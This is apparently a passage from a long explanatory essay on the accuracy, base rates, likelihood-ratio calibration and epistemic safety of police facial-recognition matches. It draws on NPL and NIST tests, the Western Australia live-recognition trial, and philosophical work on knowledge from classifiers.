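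NPL calls the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the groups face equal risks. All seven false alerts involved three volunteers, far too few to reveal any but a very large difference. At a threshold of 50 there were 21 false alerts involving ten people, and the difference was significant, with a rate of 2.67% for Black women and zero for white people. It would be surprising if that difference disappeared at 55. College of Policing guidance suggests keeping false alerts below one in 1,000. At 55, with the watchlist of 18,000, NPL's results imply a rate of about one in 1,200 for Black women, with a standard error as large as the estimate.

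The Home Office has chosen a different algorithm, from Idemia, for a new national search service. Citing NPL's tests, it says that it can use settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. To tell whether the tests could have detected a difference between groups, the police will need to know how many false positives NPL observed at those settings.

### From the test to the shop camera

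A classifier can score lower on new pictures than on the original test, even when the testers try to collect the same kind of pictures. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. Recht and colleagues thought the new pictures were slightly harder, while Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new pictures were selected. On either explanation, a small, unintended change in how pictures were selected lowered scores by more than ten points. The classifiers that did best on the old set still tended to do best on the new one. A benchmark may therefore help a police force choose between products even if its scores are a poor guide to how often the chosen product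 will fail.

Police footage differs from test photographs much more than one ImageNet set differs from another. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* that the near-perfect figures mislead because the images are too clean, the galleries are too small, and the people are not representative. NIST has added webcam pictures from service desks, which make up 14% of its data, but these are still very different from footage of a rainy street or a crowded stadium. NIST has replied that clean images are enough to reveal unequal false match rates, and that poor images may increase or reduce the inequality, depending on the algorithm. This is a fair defence of its demographic tests, but it does not establish how often a product will fail on a police force's own footage, and NIST agrees that poor images cause more misses.

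NPL's photographs for the Cognitec test were also good, with every face in focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes. But the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that the 3,813 images Police Scotland searched against the Police National Database in 2023–24 came from sources such as security cameras and crime scenes. The software's result of 3,510 out of 3,513 is weak evidence of how well it handles pictures like these. Conditions matter outdoors too. All the days of the Corsight test were bright and sunny, yet the hit rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. That range is slightly wider than the 86% to 94% across groups defined by ethnicity and sex together. NPL has no results for rain or darkness.

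The gallery in use may be far bigger than the one in the test. According to the parliamentary research office POST, the Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, about 92 times as many as NPL's gallery. If false positives grow with the size of the gallery, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to very roughly one search in six. At 0.90, the test produced no false positives in 3,914 searches. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate of one in 1,300, and so, on the same assumption, with about one in 14 on the full database. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 3,914 searches involved only 401 people.

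Testers also decide whom to include. Canmetin and colleagues point out that NPL's volunteers included relatively few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody younger, although police have stopped schoolchildren after live alerts. The volunteers in NPL's Cognitec test included a pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored as high when compared as two photographs of one person usually do. NPL left these comparisons out of its false positive rates. This was reasonable for estimating how often the software confuses unrelated people, but it means the rates don't measure the risk of mistaking a suspect for an identical twin.

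The threshold and software version in use may differ from those tested, either from the start or because they changed later. Developers often recommend a threshold based on their own trials, which may have involved a different population. Each algorithm has its own scale, so a police force that upgrades its software cannot assume that a score of 0.85 still means the same thing. NPL tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software because the Police National Database used it, although Cognitec was already selling version 5.9. Cognitec told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that later versions were more accurate and much less biased, which may be true, but the police were not using them.

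NPL's accuracy test explicitly leaves out the officers who review the candidate matches. They might catch the software's mistakes or add their own, so the error rate of the whole procedure could be lower or higher than the software's.

### Evidence from actual use

Results from live police operations avoid some of these problems because they come from real cameras, crowds and officers. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and the alerts led to 962 arrests. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, which implies that the cameras scanned more than three million faces. Canmetin and colleagues note that an independent review of the force's earlier trials could confirm only eight of 42 matches. The two results are not directly comparable, because an unconfirmed match may still be correct, but the recent record for live alerts is very good.

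Officers can stop someone after a live alert and check who they are. They often cannot do this after searching with an old picture from a shop, because the person has already left. The good record for live alerts is therefore not evidence that such searches are accurate. That record also covers only people who set off an alert, so it leaves out any wanted people who walked past the camera and were missed by the software. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that accuracy on surveillance images is much lower than in controlled settings and harder to measure, and that differences between groups may be larger than benchmarks suggest.

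Volunteers can fill part of this gap, because the testers know who they are and when they passed the camera. A police force could film volunteers with the shops' own cameras at night and search for them in its real gallery, both with and without their photographs in it. It would use its normal threshold and have its own analysts choose among the candidates. Noyes and Hill report that official guidelines for passport gates recommend independent tests, preferably in the live setting. NIST advises running bulk searches on the system in use. The force would have to repeat the test after each software update. A few hundred volunteers could show how often the system misses people in dark footage, but not whether its false match rate is below one in a million. For that, the force would still need a very large test like NIST's.

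## How much a single match proves

An officer holding a printout of a candidate match wants to know how likely it is that the man pictured is the man in the video. It is easy to confuse that probability with the similarity score or the error rate. Even a very large test would measure only how often the software errs.

The similarity score measures only how alike the two embeddings are, on a scale the developer chose. The developer could change the scale so that a typical match scored 85 instead of 60 without changing which faces matched. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* describes how software in Jacksonville, Florida, flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match" for a man who had sold a stolen car. This did not mean there was an 85% chance that Richardson was the seller. To learn how strong the evidence from a score of 85 is, someone would have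 to run the software on many pairs of photographs of known people. They could then count how often it gave that score to photographs of the same person and how often to photographs of different people.

A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the face. In *Computer assists NFI experts in comparing faces in photographs* (2022), the Netherlands Forensic Institute describes how its expert Arnout Ruifrok found that software gave high scores to pairs of photographs because both were blurred, badly lit or taken from an odd angle.

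A false match rate of one in a million means that, on average, the system wrongly reports a match in one of every million comparisons between different people. This is not the chance that a given match is wrong. Most matches could still be wrong if comparisons between two photos of the same person are rare enough.

### Searching a million faces

An invented example shows how far apart the two probabilities can be. Suppose that a product has a false match rate of one in a million per comparison. The person in the submitted photograph is in the gallery half the time, and the product then finds them 95% of the time. With a million stored faces, an average search gives:

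false candidates ≈ 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

true candidates = 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475

share of candidates who are the right person = 0.475 / 1.475 ≈ 32%.

With only 10,000 stored faces, the average search returns 0.01 false candidates and still 0.475 true ones, so about 98% of candidates are correct. The software, the threshold and the photograph could be the same in both searches.

The least certain of these assumptions is that the person is in the gallery half the time. This is a base rate, the frequency of something before anyone looks at the evidence in the case. Changing it while keeping the other assumptions gives these results:

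| How often the person is in the gallery | Candidates who are right, 1,000,000 faces | Candidates who are right, 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46% | 99% |
| 50% | 32% | 98% |
| 10% | 9% | 90% |
| 1% | 1% | 49% |

When a police force searches its custody photographs for a burglar, there may be a good chance that he is in the collection because he has been arrested before. For a tourist who got into a fight, the chance may be tiny. The software's score does not take this difference into account. A force could estimate this base rate by counting how many offenders identified by DNA or other evidence in solved cases were already in the collection.

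The 32% is an average over all candidates, including those from searches that returned several people, of whom at most one can be right. If a search of the million faces returned exactly one person, there would be a 47.5% chance that this was the right person.

Poor photographs also change the calculation. If a dark picture reduced the product's success rate from 95% to 30% but did not change the false match rate, only 13% of candidates from the larger gallery would be right. The false match rate may also rise or fall, depending on the gallery. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026), in *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, searched small galleries of 167 computer-generated faces with an ArcFace network. Heavy blur and low resolution caused many more misses, but false positives were generally most common when the submitted image was good.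 They cite other research in which false positives could increase substantially when the gallery images were degraded too, which fits what Ruifrok found. Searching with a blurred picture is therefore probably safer in a gallery of sharp custody photographs than in a gallery of stills from other cameras.

### The trial in Western Australia

Live face recognition compares a large crowd with a short list. Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia parked camera vans at 43 locations and compared passers-by with an alert list of wanted, missing and other people. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The police report this as an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the share of all faces scanned. The same nine errors give very different rates when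 compared with other totals:

| Total | Size | Rate of incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 1,380,882 | 0.00065% |
| Alerts | 292 | 3.1% |
| Comparisons of one face with one listed person | about 5.5 billion | about 1 in 600 million |

The last row assumes that the list always held about 4,000 people, the number given in Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. That row is closest to a false match rate in the usual sense, although Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* uses the term for the 0.00065% figure.

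An officer who has just received an alert needs the middle row. About 97% of alerts were correct, which is a very good result. The share was slightly lower after three months, when Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported eight incorrect alerts out of 209, or 3.8%, from 905,117 faces. The rate per face is little help in judging a particular alert, because nearly everyone who walked past was not on the list. A camera that never issued an alert would have an incorrect-alert rate of zero per face. Essex Police in England had a similarly impressive overall accuracy of 99.9997%, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025), but one of its 61 alerts, or 1.6%, was wrong.

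The short list partly explains why so many of the Australian alerts were correct. If false alerts grow in proportion to the length of the list, a list of a million people would have produced about 2,250 false alerts. Roughly eight alerts in nine would then have been wrong, unless some of the additional people also walked past the vans.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objects to the police's percentage for another reason. In Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), he argues that nobody will know the true error rate until the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half were not convicted. His figure would measure convictions rather than the accuracy of the matches, so it would count an error if the system correctly recognized a woman with an outstanding warrant and a court later acquitted her. The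 police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that officers only talked to the nine people wrongly flagged and arrested none of them.

The Australian figures, like those for the Metropolitan Police's live alerts, leave out people on the list whom the system missed. The Western Australia Police Force's high threshold makes such misses more likely. Its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) names missed identifications as a risk for young children and for people whose stored photographs are several years old. Counting the misses would require a test with volunteers.

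The summary also does not show whether officers confirmed all of the other 283 alerts. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) is clearer. For one day in December 2025, it lists 15 alerts from 40,766 faces. The force confirmed 13 as true and counted the other two as true without confirmation. The register also gives the watchlist size for each deployment, so readers can work out the number of comparisons.

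### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists have a way of expressing what one comparison contributes without guessing at the base rate. The likelihood ratio, as Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, define it, compares how probable an observation would be under two competing hypotheses. For a face match,

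likelihood ratio = probability of this score if the photographs show the same person / probability of this score if they show two different people from the relevant population.

Suppose software gives a score of about 0.6 to 40 in every 1,000 same-person pairs and to two in every 1,000 different-person pairs. A score of 0.6 is then 20 times as likely if the two images show the same person as if they show different people, which is a likelihood ratio of 20. A ratio of 1 would favour neither possibility, and a ratio below 1 would suggest different people.

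The ratio is not the odds that the match is right. To get those, one has to multiply it by the odds from before the comparison:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

In the invented search of a million faces, a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 divided by one in a million, or 950,000. But before the search, each person in the gallery had only about a one-in-two-million chance of being the person sought. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.475 to 1, the same 32% chance as before. Aggadi and colleagues warn that very small odds beforehand can overwhelm even a large ratio, much as a strong alibi can. The odds beforehand would be far higher if a detective already suspected a man because of his fingerprints, but not if the detective suspected him only because the search returned him, since that would count the same evidence twice.

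The *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* describes widespread adoption of likelihood ratios for reporting face comparisons. To convert the software's score into a likelihood ratio, an examiner first has the software score many same-person and different-person pairs that resemble the case photographs. In the next step, called calibration, the examiner either fits a curve to each set of scores or uses a statistical method, logistic regression, to convert any score directly into a ratio. The examiner then checks the ratios on pairs that were not used for calibration.

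For poor images, Ruifrok compares the disputed picture with a database of consenting volunteers. If the picture scores highly against people who are clearly someone else, its quality is too low for the software to tell faces apart well. He can then take this into account when judging how much the suspect's score proves.

Most methods use only how similar two faces are. Ribeiro, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the evidential value of low-quality face images with aggregation*, also consider how typical the faces are. Two photographs of a man with ordinary features may be very similar, but they may also resemble photographs of many other men. The same similarity between two unusual faces is stronger evidence that they belong to one person. Their statistical model needs even more data because it has to estimate which faces are ordinary in the relevant population.

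### Results on poor images

Researchers measure the quality of likelihood ratios with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, written C<sub>llr</sub>:

C<sub>llr</sub> = ½ [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs].

A perfect system scores 0, and a system that gives no information because it always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1. Confident mistakes raise the score the most. For a pair of strangers, a ratio of 2 adds about 1.6 to the sum used to calculate the second average, while a ratio of 1,000 adds about 10.

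Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues (2024), in *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video*, tried three networks on a European proficiency test that compared police photographs with security video. ArcFace's error score (lower is better) was close to 1, so it was almost useless, and FaceNet's was 0.8. QMagFace, which takes image quality into account, scored 0.26 with one way of combining frames and 0.13 with another, while the human experts scored about 0.46. Sharpening the images with an AI program called CodeFormer made the results worse, possibly because it added details that the real faces did not have. New South Wales Police adopted an open-source system called FaceNet in 2018, according to Biometric Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec's facial recognition* (2025), but the test does not show how well that force's version performs.

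The network's lead over the experts is encouraging but uncertain, because the test had only 17 comparisons and 0.13 was the best result from the many combinations the researchers tried. They also found that calibration worked better with faces that shared attributes such as pose or expression than with random faces.

Ribeiro and colleagues used a larger collection, in which five cameras photographed 130 people at three distances. They compared each image with a good reference photograph, then did the same with the average embedding of each person's five images at each distance. The table gives the cost at each distance.

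| Distance from the camera | Single images | Five images averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 metres | 0.545 | 0.327 |
| 2.6 metres | 0.143 | 0.069 |
| 1.0 metre | 0.043 | 0.081 |

Averaging helped with the poorer images, but not with the closest ones. In the researchers' example, 12 of one person's 15 single images favoured the wrong hypothesis, although the same network scored 99.83% on Labeled Faces in the Wild. One image gave a ratio of about 134 to 1 in favour of the photographs showing different people. The averages for the three distances all favoured the correct hypothesis, with ratios of about 3, 74 and 1,800. This person must have been unusually difficult, since the results for the whole collection were much better. An examiner could not have corrected the errors by multiplying the ratios from several frames, because images of one person are not independent evidence.

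Human examiners have trouble with calibration too. They usually report conclusions in phrases such as "strong support for same person", and some scales attach a range of likelihood ratios to each phrase. Aggadi and colleagues estimated the actual ratios from examiners' answers in several tests. In the European tests of 2018 and 2022, the highest ratio for any pair was about 50, and 93% of examiners had chosen a phrase that implied a higher one. The researchers conclude that the usual wording can overstate the evidence by several orders of magnitude.

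Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist who commented on earlier work with the same method, objected that pooled answers may not represent any individual examiner. Aggadi and colleagues reply that they were assessing the scales, not individuals. Some of the tests were also deliberately hard, and tests of this size could not easily establish a ratio of 10,000 even if examiners' conclusions warranted it. But the difficulty of establishing that ratio is also a reason not to use a phrase that implies it.

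### Whether a ratio can replace an explanation

People often ask for an explanation because they want to know how much weight to give a result. A well-calibrated likelihood ratio can be a better guide to this than a description of the face. The weight of a shared feature, such as a crooked nose, depends on how many other men have one, and Ribeiro and colleagues know of no systematic database of how common facial features are. Durán and colleagues compare the expert's position with that of someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 75% chance of rain, without understanding meteorology. But unlike forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, examiners often never learn who was in the video, so they depend on the pairs they used for calibration.

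A ratio cannot reveal a problem that is absent from the pairs used to calculate it, such as identical glasses on two different men, but an explanation might. Ruifrok had to find out for himself that blur was raising the scores before he could adjust his method. Durán and colleagues note that DNA software won acceptance partly because statisticians understand what every parameter in its model means. With a face-recognition network, examiners have to discover influences such as blur by experiment.

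The Netherlands Forensic Institute therefore also has three experts examine the faces independently, and it reports their assessment alongside the software's ratio. Ruifrok points out that experts can discuss with one another, but not with the software, whether a line is a wrinkle or a shadow. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Automatic face comparison* (2024) says the institute reassesses for each case whether the algorithm is suitable. *Forensic Facial Recognition Risk Management Workflow for Law Enforcement* (Macarulla Rodriguez, Unzueta and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes validating the method first and then interpreting its result for the particular case.

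A person who has been matched can also dispute the ratio. Their defence lawyer can ask which photographs the examiner used for calibration, whether they were as dark as the one from the shop, and how much the ratio changes with a different set. The examiner can answer by repeating the calculation.

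## Whether a correct match amounts to knowledge

An officer who receives a correct face match may have good reason to believe it, including a well-calibrated likelihood ratio, and still not know that the two photographs show the same man. This is because people can have good reasons for a true belief and still be right by luck.

The standard example is a stopped clock. Someone glances at a clock that reads 8:14 and believes that it is 8:14. The belief is justified, since clocks are usually right, and it happens to be true. But the clock stopped days ago, and a glance one minute later would have produced a false belief. Most philosophers conclude that this person does not know the time.

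On a popular account, the belief lacks safety, meaning that it could easily have been false. Jonathan Vandenburgh defines this more exactly in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, using possible worlds, which are ways things might have been. If *d*(*w*, *w*′) measures how much a possible world *w*′ differs from the actual world *w*, a belief is safe when it is true in every world where the person still holds it and

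*d*(*w*, *w*′) < ε,

for some small distance ε. A face match is safe in this sense if, in every similar situation where the software still reports a match, the photographs really do show the same person. Not everyone agrees that knowledge requires safety. Ernest Sosa, who proposed the condition, abandoned it for a time and later returned to a more elaborate version.

Nagel argues that it matters whether a true belief is also safe when nobody has told us the truth, because we then need sources that could not easily be wrong. This is her answer to Plato's observation that a traveller who guesses the right road to Larissa arrives just as surely as one who knows it. An officer with an unconfirmed match is in the position Nagel describes.

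### Nagel's case for FaceNet

Nagel thinks it is easy to find safety in FaceNet, meaning that its correct judgements could not easily have been wrong. Its training tends to divide the space of faces into regions, one for each person. She compares the result to a Voronoi diagram, in which every point belongs to the nearest of several anchors, as when a town assigns each house to the nearest school. If a new photograph of Tom Hanks falls well inside his region, a slightly different expression or angle would shift its position a little but keep it in that region, so the system would still give the right name.

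Such regions also have no dents or holes. If two photographs fall in Hanks's region, so does every point on the line between them. A few examples can therefore cover a great many possible photographs.

Nagel accepts that borders can be blurred, especially partway through training. You may recognize a minor celebrity from the front but not in a dim side view. If you happen to name him correctly from the side, your answer is correct but not safe, because a small change in the image would have led you to another name. She argues that this blurring does not affect photographs far from any border.

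FaceNet fits this description only approximately. In Google's tests it made both kinds of error at a single threshold, so some photographs of one person lie further apart than some photographs of different people. Nagel's claim is about photographs well inside a region, so these errors do not refute it, but they mean that a user needs to know whether a particular photograph lies well inside one.

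### Right for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh argues that even a very reliable classifier may fail to give its users knowledge:

1. We should stop investigating a question, or act on an answer, only when we know the answer.
2. Knowledge requires safety.
3. A classifier can be highly accurate because it responds to a feature that has no real connection with the question.
4. There may then be a similar case in which the feature is present and the classifier's answer is wrong.
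5. Users of such a classifier do not know that its results are true, even when they are.

The first premise is too strong for police leads, because detectives follow up names when they do not yet know who is guilty. The premise is more plausible for an arrest.

A feature of the kind in the third premise is called a shortcut. For example, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect Covid in chest X-rays in the same way as several published detectors. Their 408 X-rays of Covid patients came from publications and websites, while the 112,120 others came from a single American hospital. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

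Part of the reason was that the small marker showing which side of an X-ray is left or right differed in style between the two sources. When the researchers gave an uninfected patient's X-ray a marker typical of the Covid images, the network's estimated odds of Covid rose. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top edge of the picture had the same effect. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. A correct diagnosis from such a network is unsafe if the network could easily have given the same diagnosis had the patient been uninfected but the marker unchanged.

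Testing in a new hospital does not always expose a shortcut. For example, the networks could detect a patient's sex in both collections of images. If more men than women had Covid in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still score well in the second hospital.

### Which cases are similar?

Nagel and Vandenburgh reach different conclusions partly because they imagine different changes. Nagel imagines a slightly different photograph of the same person. Vandenburgh also imagines a different person or patient in a photograph with the same irrelevant features.

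He warns against measuring similarity by comparing the images themselves. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, most of the pixels change although the situation is nearly the same. Conversely, if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's, the network would receive the same image in a very different situation.

The distinction is important when a match is close to the threshold, as when two photographs of one man are 1.23 apart and FaceNet's threshold is 1.242. By Nagel's standard the correct result is unsafe, because slightly worse lighting could have reversed it. Vandenburgh's definition counts only situations in which the system still reports a match, so the lighting alone would not make the match unsafe. It would be unsafe if a stranger's photograph could also easily have come within 1.242. A false match is the more serious danger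 for a suspect, and a distance of 0.3 gives much better protection against it.

A result can be safe even when the program responds to an irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh imagines a program that receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1, and has to report *x*. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and reports 1 if *z* is above 0.5. When *x* is 1, changing *y* from 0 to 1 raises *z* from 1 to 1.3, but the program's answer is always right. In the same way, a beard could raise a similarity score without changing any decision. Testers therefore have to find out whether an irrelevant feature changes the network's answers.

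### Beards, blur and backgrounds

Beards affect the networks' results. *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (2023) grouped pairs of photographs of men by how similar their facial hair was. The false match rate differed between the best and worst categories by a factor of 10.7 for African American men and 25.9 for white men. *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024) found that scores fall when one face is bearded and the other clean-shaven, whether or not the photographs show the same man. This effect does not lower the score of two strangers who both have beards.

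A shared beard is some evidence that two photos show the same man, because many men keep their beards for years. But many other men have beards, so a correct match between two bearded faces may be less safe than its score suggests. The 2023 study reduced the two factors to 1.8 and 1.3 by adjusting the threshold to the similarity of the facial hair. The researchers could do this without knowing how the network represents a beard.

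Poor images can also raise scores between strangers. In the presentation *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) showed that comparisons with tiny images, 32 pixels by 24, could produce high scores for different people. False matches also increased as faces turned away from the camera. He advises keeping unusual images like these out of the network.

The evidence about backgrounds comes mainly from studies of animal photographs. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) cites research in which wildlife-photo classifiers memorized the scenery and did worse at new sites, and it extends the finding to networks that tell individual jaguars apart. Background is probably a smaller problem for FaceNet, which receives a tight crop of the face.

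Face networks also have the opposite weakness of ignoring features that matter. According to *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways* (2020), the networks best at ignoring changes in lighting, angle and expression also seem most likely to ignore differences that are obvious to people.

### Twins and look-alikes

Tests on twins show how much a network can miss. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested algorithms on twins for NIST in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*. The table gives the false match rates on twins for five of the most accurate algorithms, at a threshold that wrongly matched one in 10,000 same-sex pairs from the general population.

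| Pair | Wrongly matched |
|---|---|
| General population, same sex | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins, different sex | 2.9% to 16.2% |
| Fraternal twins, same sex | 78.3% to 84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |

Algorithms that were better at matching ordinary faces were no better at telling same-sex twins apart. Raising the match threshold enough to tell twins apart would make the algorithms reject too many genuine matches to be useful.

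Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, gave networks an easier test by choosing thresholds for twins. On photographs of 80 pairs of celebrity twins, 12 publicly documented networks were right 73% to 77% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The same networks averaged at least 97% on five standard tests. More than half of the pairs had a mole or other skin mark that could distinguish them, but the network the researchers examined made almost no use of these marks. When the researchers erased a visible mark from one twin's photographs, the embeddings hardly changed.

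One possible reason is that developers often flip training photographs from left to right, which teaches a network to ignore which side of the face a mole is on. But retraining without the flips raised accuracy only to 78.6%, which was not a significant improvement. In an older experiment that Zang and colleagues describe, people with unlimited time could tell whether two pictures showed identical twins or one person 93% of the time, often by looking for moles and freckles.

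Nagel allows that the regions of some twins may coincide. She can still say that other people's matches are safe, because a suspect without a twin could not easily have had one. But a correct match to a man whose identical twin lives in the same town is unsafe. The officer cannot tell from the score whether the suspect has an identical twin, but can ask. Grother puts identical twins at about 0.7% of people in the United States.

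Unrelated look-alikes are harder to rule out, since the suspect may never have met them. A stricter threshold excludes most of them, but people also find the remaining ones hard to distinguish. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of clear portraits that four commercial algorithms had falsely matched, without revealing the algorithms' decisions. People wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs matched at settings that allowed between one false match in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and 21% of those matched at settings between one in 100,000 and one in a million. An officer's visual check of the photographs is therefore a weaker safeguard against the false matches that survive a strict threshold.

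### People who are not on file

Nagel's argument concerns people the system already has on file. She says an image can be recognized when it lies closer to other images of the same person than to anyone else's, which requires the system to have other images of that person. Grother makes a similar assumption explicit when he says that a search with a leading algorithm will always succeed if, among other conditions, the right person is in the database.

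The regions of a Voronoi diagram cover the whole space. If a burglar is not in the gallery, his photograph still falls in the region of someone who is, and that person is innocent. The photograph may fall well inside that region, so that small changes in lighting or expression lead to the same wrong name. Stability under small changes makes a judgement safe only if the judgement is true.

With a threshold, a search returns nobody if no one in the gallery scores high enough. But in a gallery of millions, some innocent person may score above even a strict threshold.

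The possibility of absence also affects matches that are correct. Vandenburgh describes a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Its correct Covid diagnoses can be safe where SARS is very rare, but not in a hospital with many SARS patients, where a patient with the same result could easily have had SARS. He suggests treating an alternative as close when its probability, given the classifier's result, is above some level.

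On this approach, the safety of a face match depends on the search that produced it. In the earlier invented example, about 2% of candidates were wrong when the gallery held 10,000 faces and included the person sought in half of searches. About 91% were wrong when the gallery held a million faces and included the person in 10% of searches. A correct match from the second search is unsafe, even if the software and the two photographs are the same as in the first.

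### Deliberate deception

People may also try to fool a face-recognition system. Grother distinguishes impersonating someone from avoiding recognition, and describes passport photographs that combine two faces so that both people can use the document. An altered image can look normal to a person and still cause an error. Someone with access to a network's parameters could also change them in advance so that the network fails only in chosen cases. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss both problems because they use unaltered photographs and are unlikely to include the chosen cases.

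Nagel leaves altered images out of her account. Vandenburgh argues that the mere possibility of deception does not rule out knowledge. A zoo could disguise a mule as a zebra, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras. Knowledge depends on whether deception is likely where the system is used, and operators can make it less likely by controlling access to the images and the software. A photograph police took of someone in custody is less likely to be deceptive than one from an anonymous social media account.

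### The Blue Bus

Vandenburgh compares some classifiers' results to purely statistical evidence. In a well-known hypothetical, a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence about its owner is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. The company is probably responsible, but that probability is not enough to hold it liable or to stop looking for an eyewitness. The figure would have been 80% whichever company's bus had crashed, so it is not connected to this crash.

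A classifier can be accurate without using its input. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that never reports the disease is right for 98% of patients, whatever their X-rays show.

In one important respect, a face match is more like an eyewitness's evidence than like the 80% figure, because it depends on what happened. If another man had robbed the shop, the video would have shown his face, and the software would probably have returned a different person or nobody. The match depends less on who robbed the shop when blur or a common type of beard produces much of the score.

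But the match shows only that the suspect resembles the robber. Suppose five men in the city would score above the threshold, one of them is the robber, and the police have only one of the five on file. If the robber was no more likely than the others to be on file, the chance that the police have the right man is one in five. Identifying him from the resemblance then depends on counting men, much as the case against the company depends on counting buses, and the probability is lower than the 80% in the bus case. An eyewitness who briefly saw a stranger faces the same difficulty, unlike someone who recognizes her own husband.

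### Only the failures that are likely?

Reliabilists can reply that only failures likely to occur in actual use matter. Vandenburgh discusses a classifier that tells gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the background. If gulls are nearly always over water and warblers nearly always over land, the classifier will nearly always be right. A reliabilist sees no reason to reject it for misclassifying a warbler over water, because it is unlikely to be shown one.

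Vandenburgh calls the classifier's correct answers unsafe because it would also have labeled a warbler over the same water a gull. But he also says a classifier has to withstand only the changes its users can expect, and in discussing SARS he treats rare alternatives as irrelevant. If warblers over water are rare enough, the same reasoning should make the gull identifications safe. He acknowledges that it is hard to decide whether to treat animals and backgrounds as independent.

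The reliabilist reply is convincing for a phone lock, because the owner rarely has to worry about strangers with a similar face. It is less convincing for police searches, because police often do not learn which matches were false and so have little evidence about which failures are likely. A failure that is rare overall may also be very likely for one suspect, such as a man with a twin. Reliabilists can respond by measuring the error rate for people like him. In practice, they and Vandenburgh would then want many of the same tests, including comparisons of siblings and of strangers with similar beards, and searches for people who are not in the gallery.

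### Classifiers that decline to answer

A system could also avoid some unsafe answers by not giving them. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, developed a program that looks for training examples close to each new input at several stages of the network. It then adds one of three labels to the network's answer:

- "I know", if all the neighbouring examples belong to the class that the network chose.
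- "I may know", if some belong to that class and others do not.
- "I don't know", if none belongs to that class or a stage has no neighbours at all.

One version uses a fixed number of nearest examples, so it always finds some, however strange the new input, just as a ranked face search always returns a candidate. Another accepts only examples within a fixed distance, so it may find none. Virani and colleagues compared the second version with the usual method, in which the program gives no answer if the network's highest softmax share is too low. The table shows results for handwritten digits and traffic signs, including images altered to make the network misclassify them.

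| Images | Usual method: answered | Correct when answered | Fixed distance: "I know" | Correct when "I know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 62.2% | 99.8% | 59.0% | 99.7% |
| Altered digits | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0% | none given |
| Signs | 46.6% | 100% | 48.8% | 99.9% |
| Altered signs | 63.1% | 6.4% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The two methods perform about equally well on ordinary images. On altered digits, the usual method answers more often than it does on ordinary ones and is nearly always wrong, while the new method never reports "I know". The new method is less successful with altered signs. It still labels 14% of them "I know", and is nearly always wrong when it does. It also withholds "I know" from 41% of ordinary digits, although the network classified about nine in ten of those correctly.

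Virani and colleagues did not test the method on faces. They note that searching for neighbours is slow with large collections, and that images may be close mathematically without being alike in the way that matters. A face search could use a similar rule and name someone only when exactly one person in the gallery is close enough to the submitted photograph. This would help when the person sought is not in the gallery and nobody there looks much like him, or when a photograph lies between two people's regions. It would not help an innocent man whose identical twin committed the crime if only the innocent man is on file, because every photograph close to the one from the crime scene would be labelled with his name.

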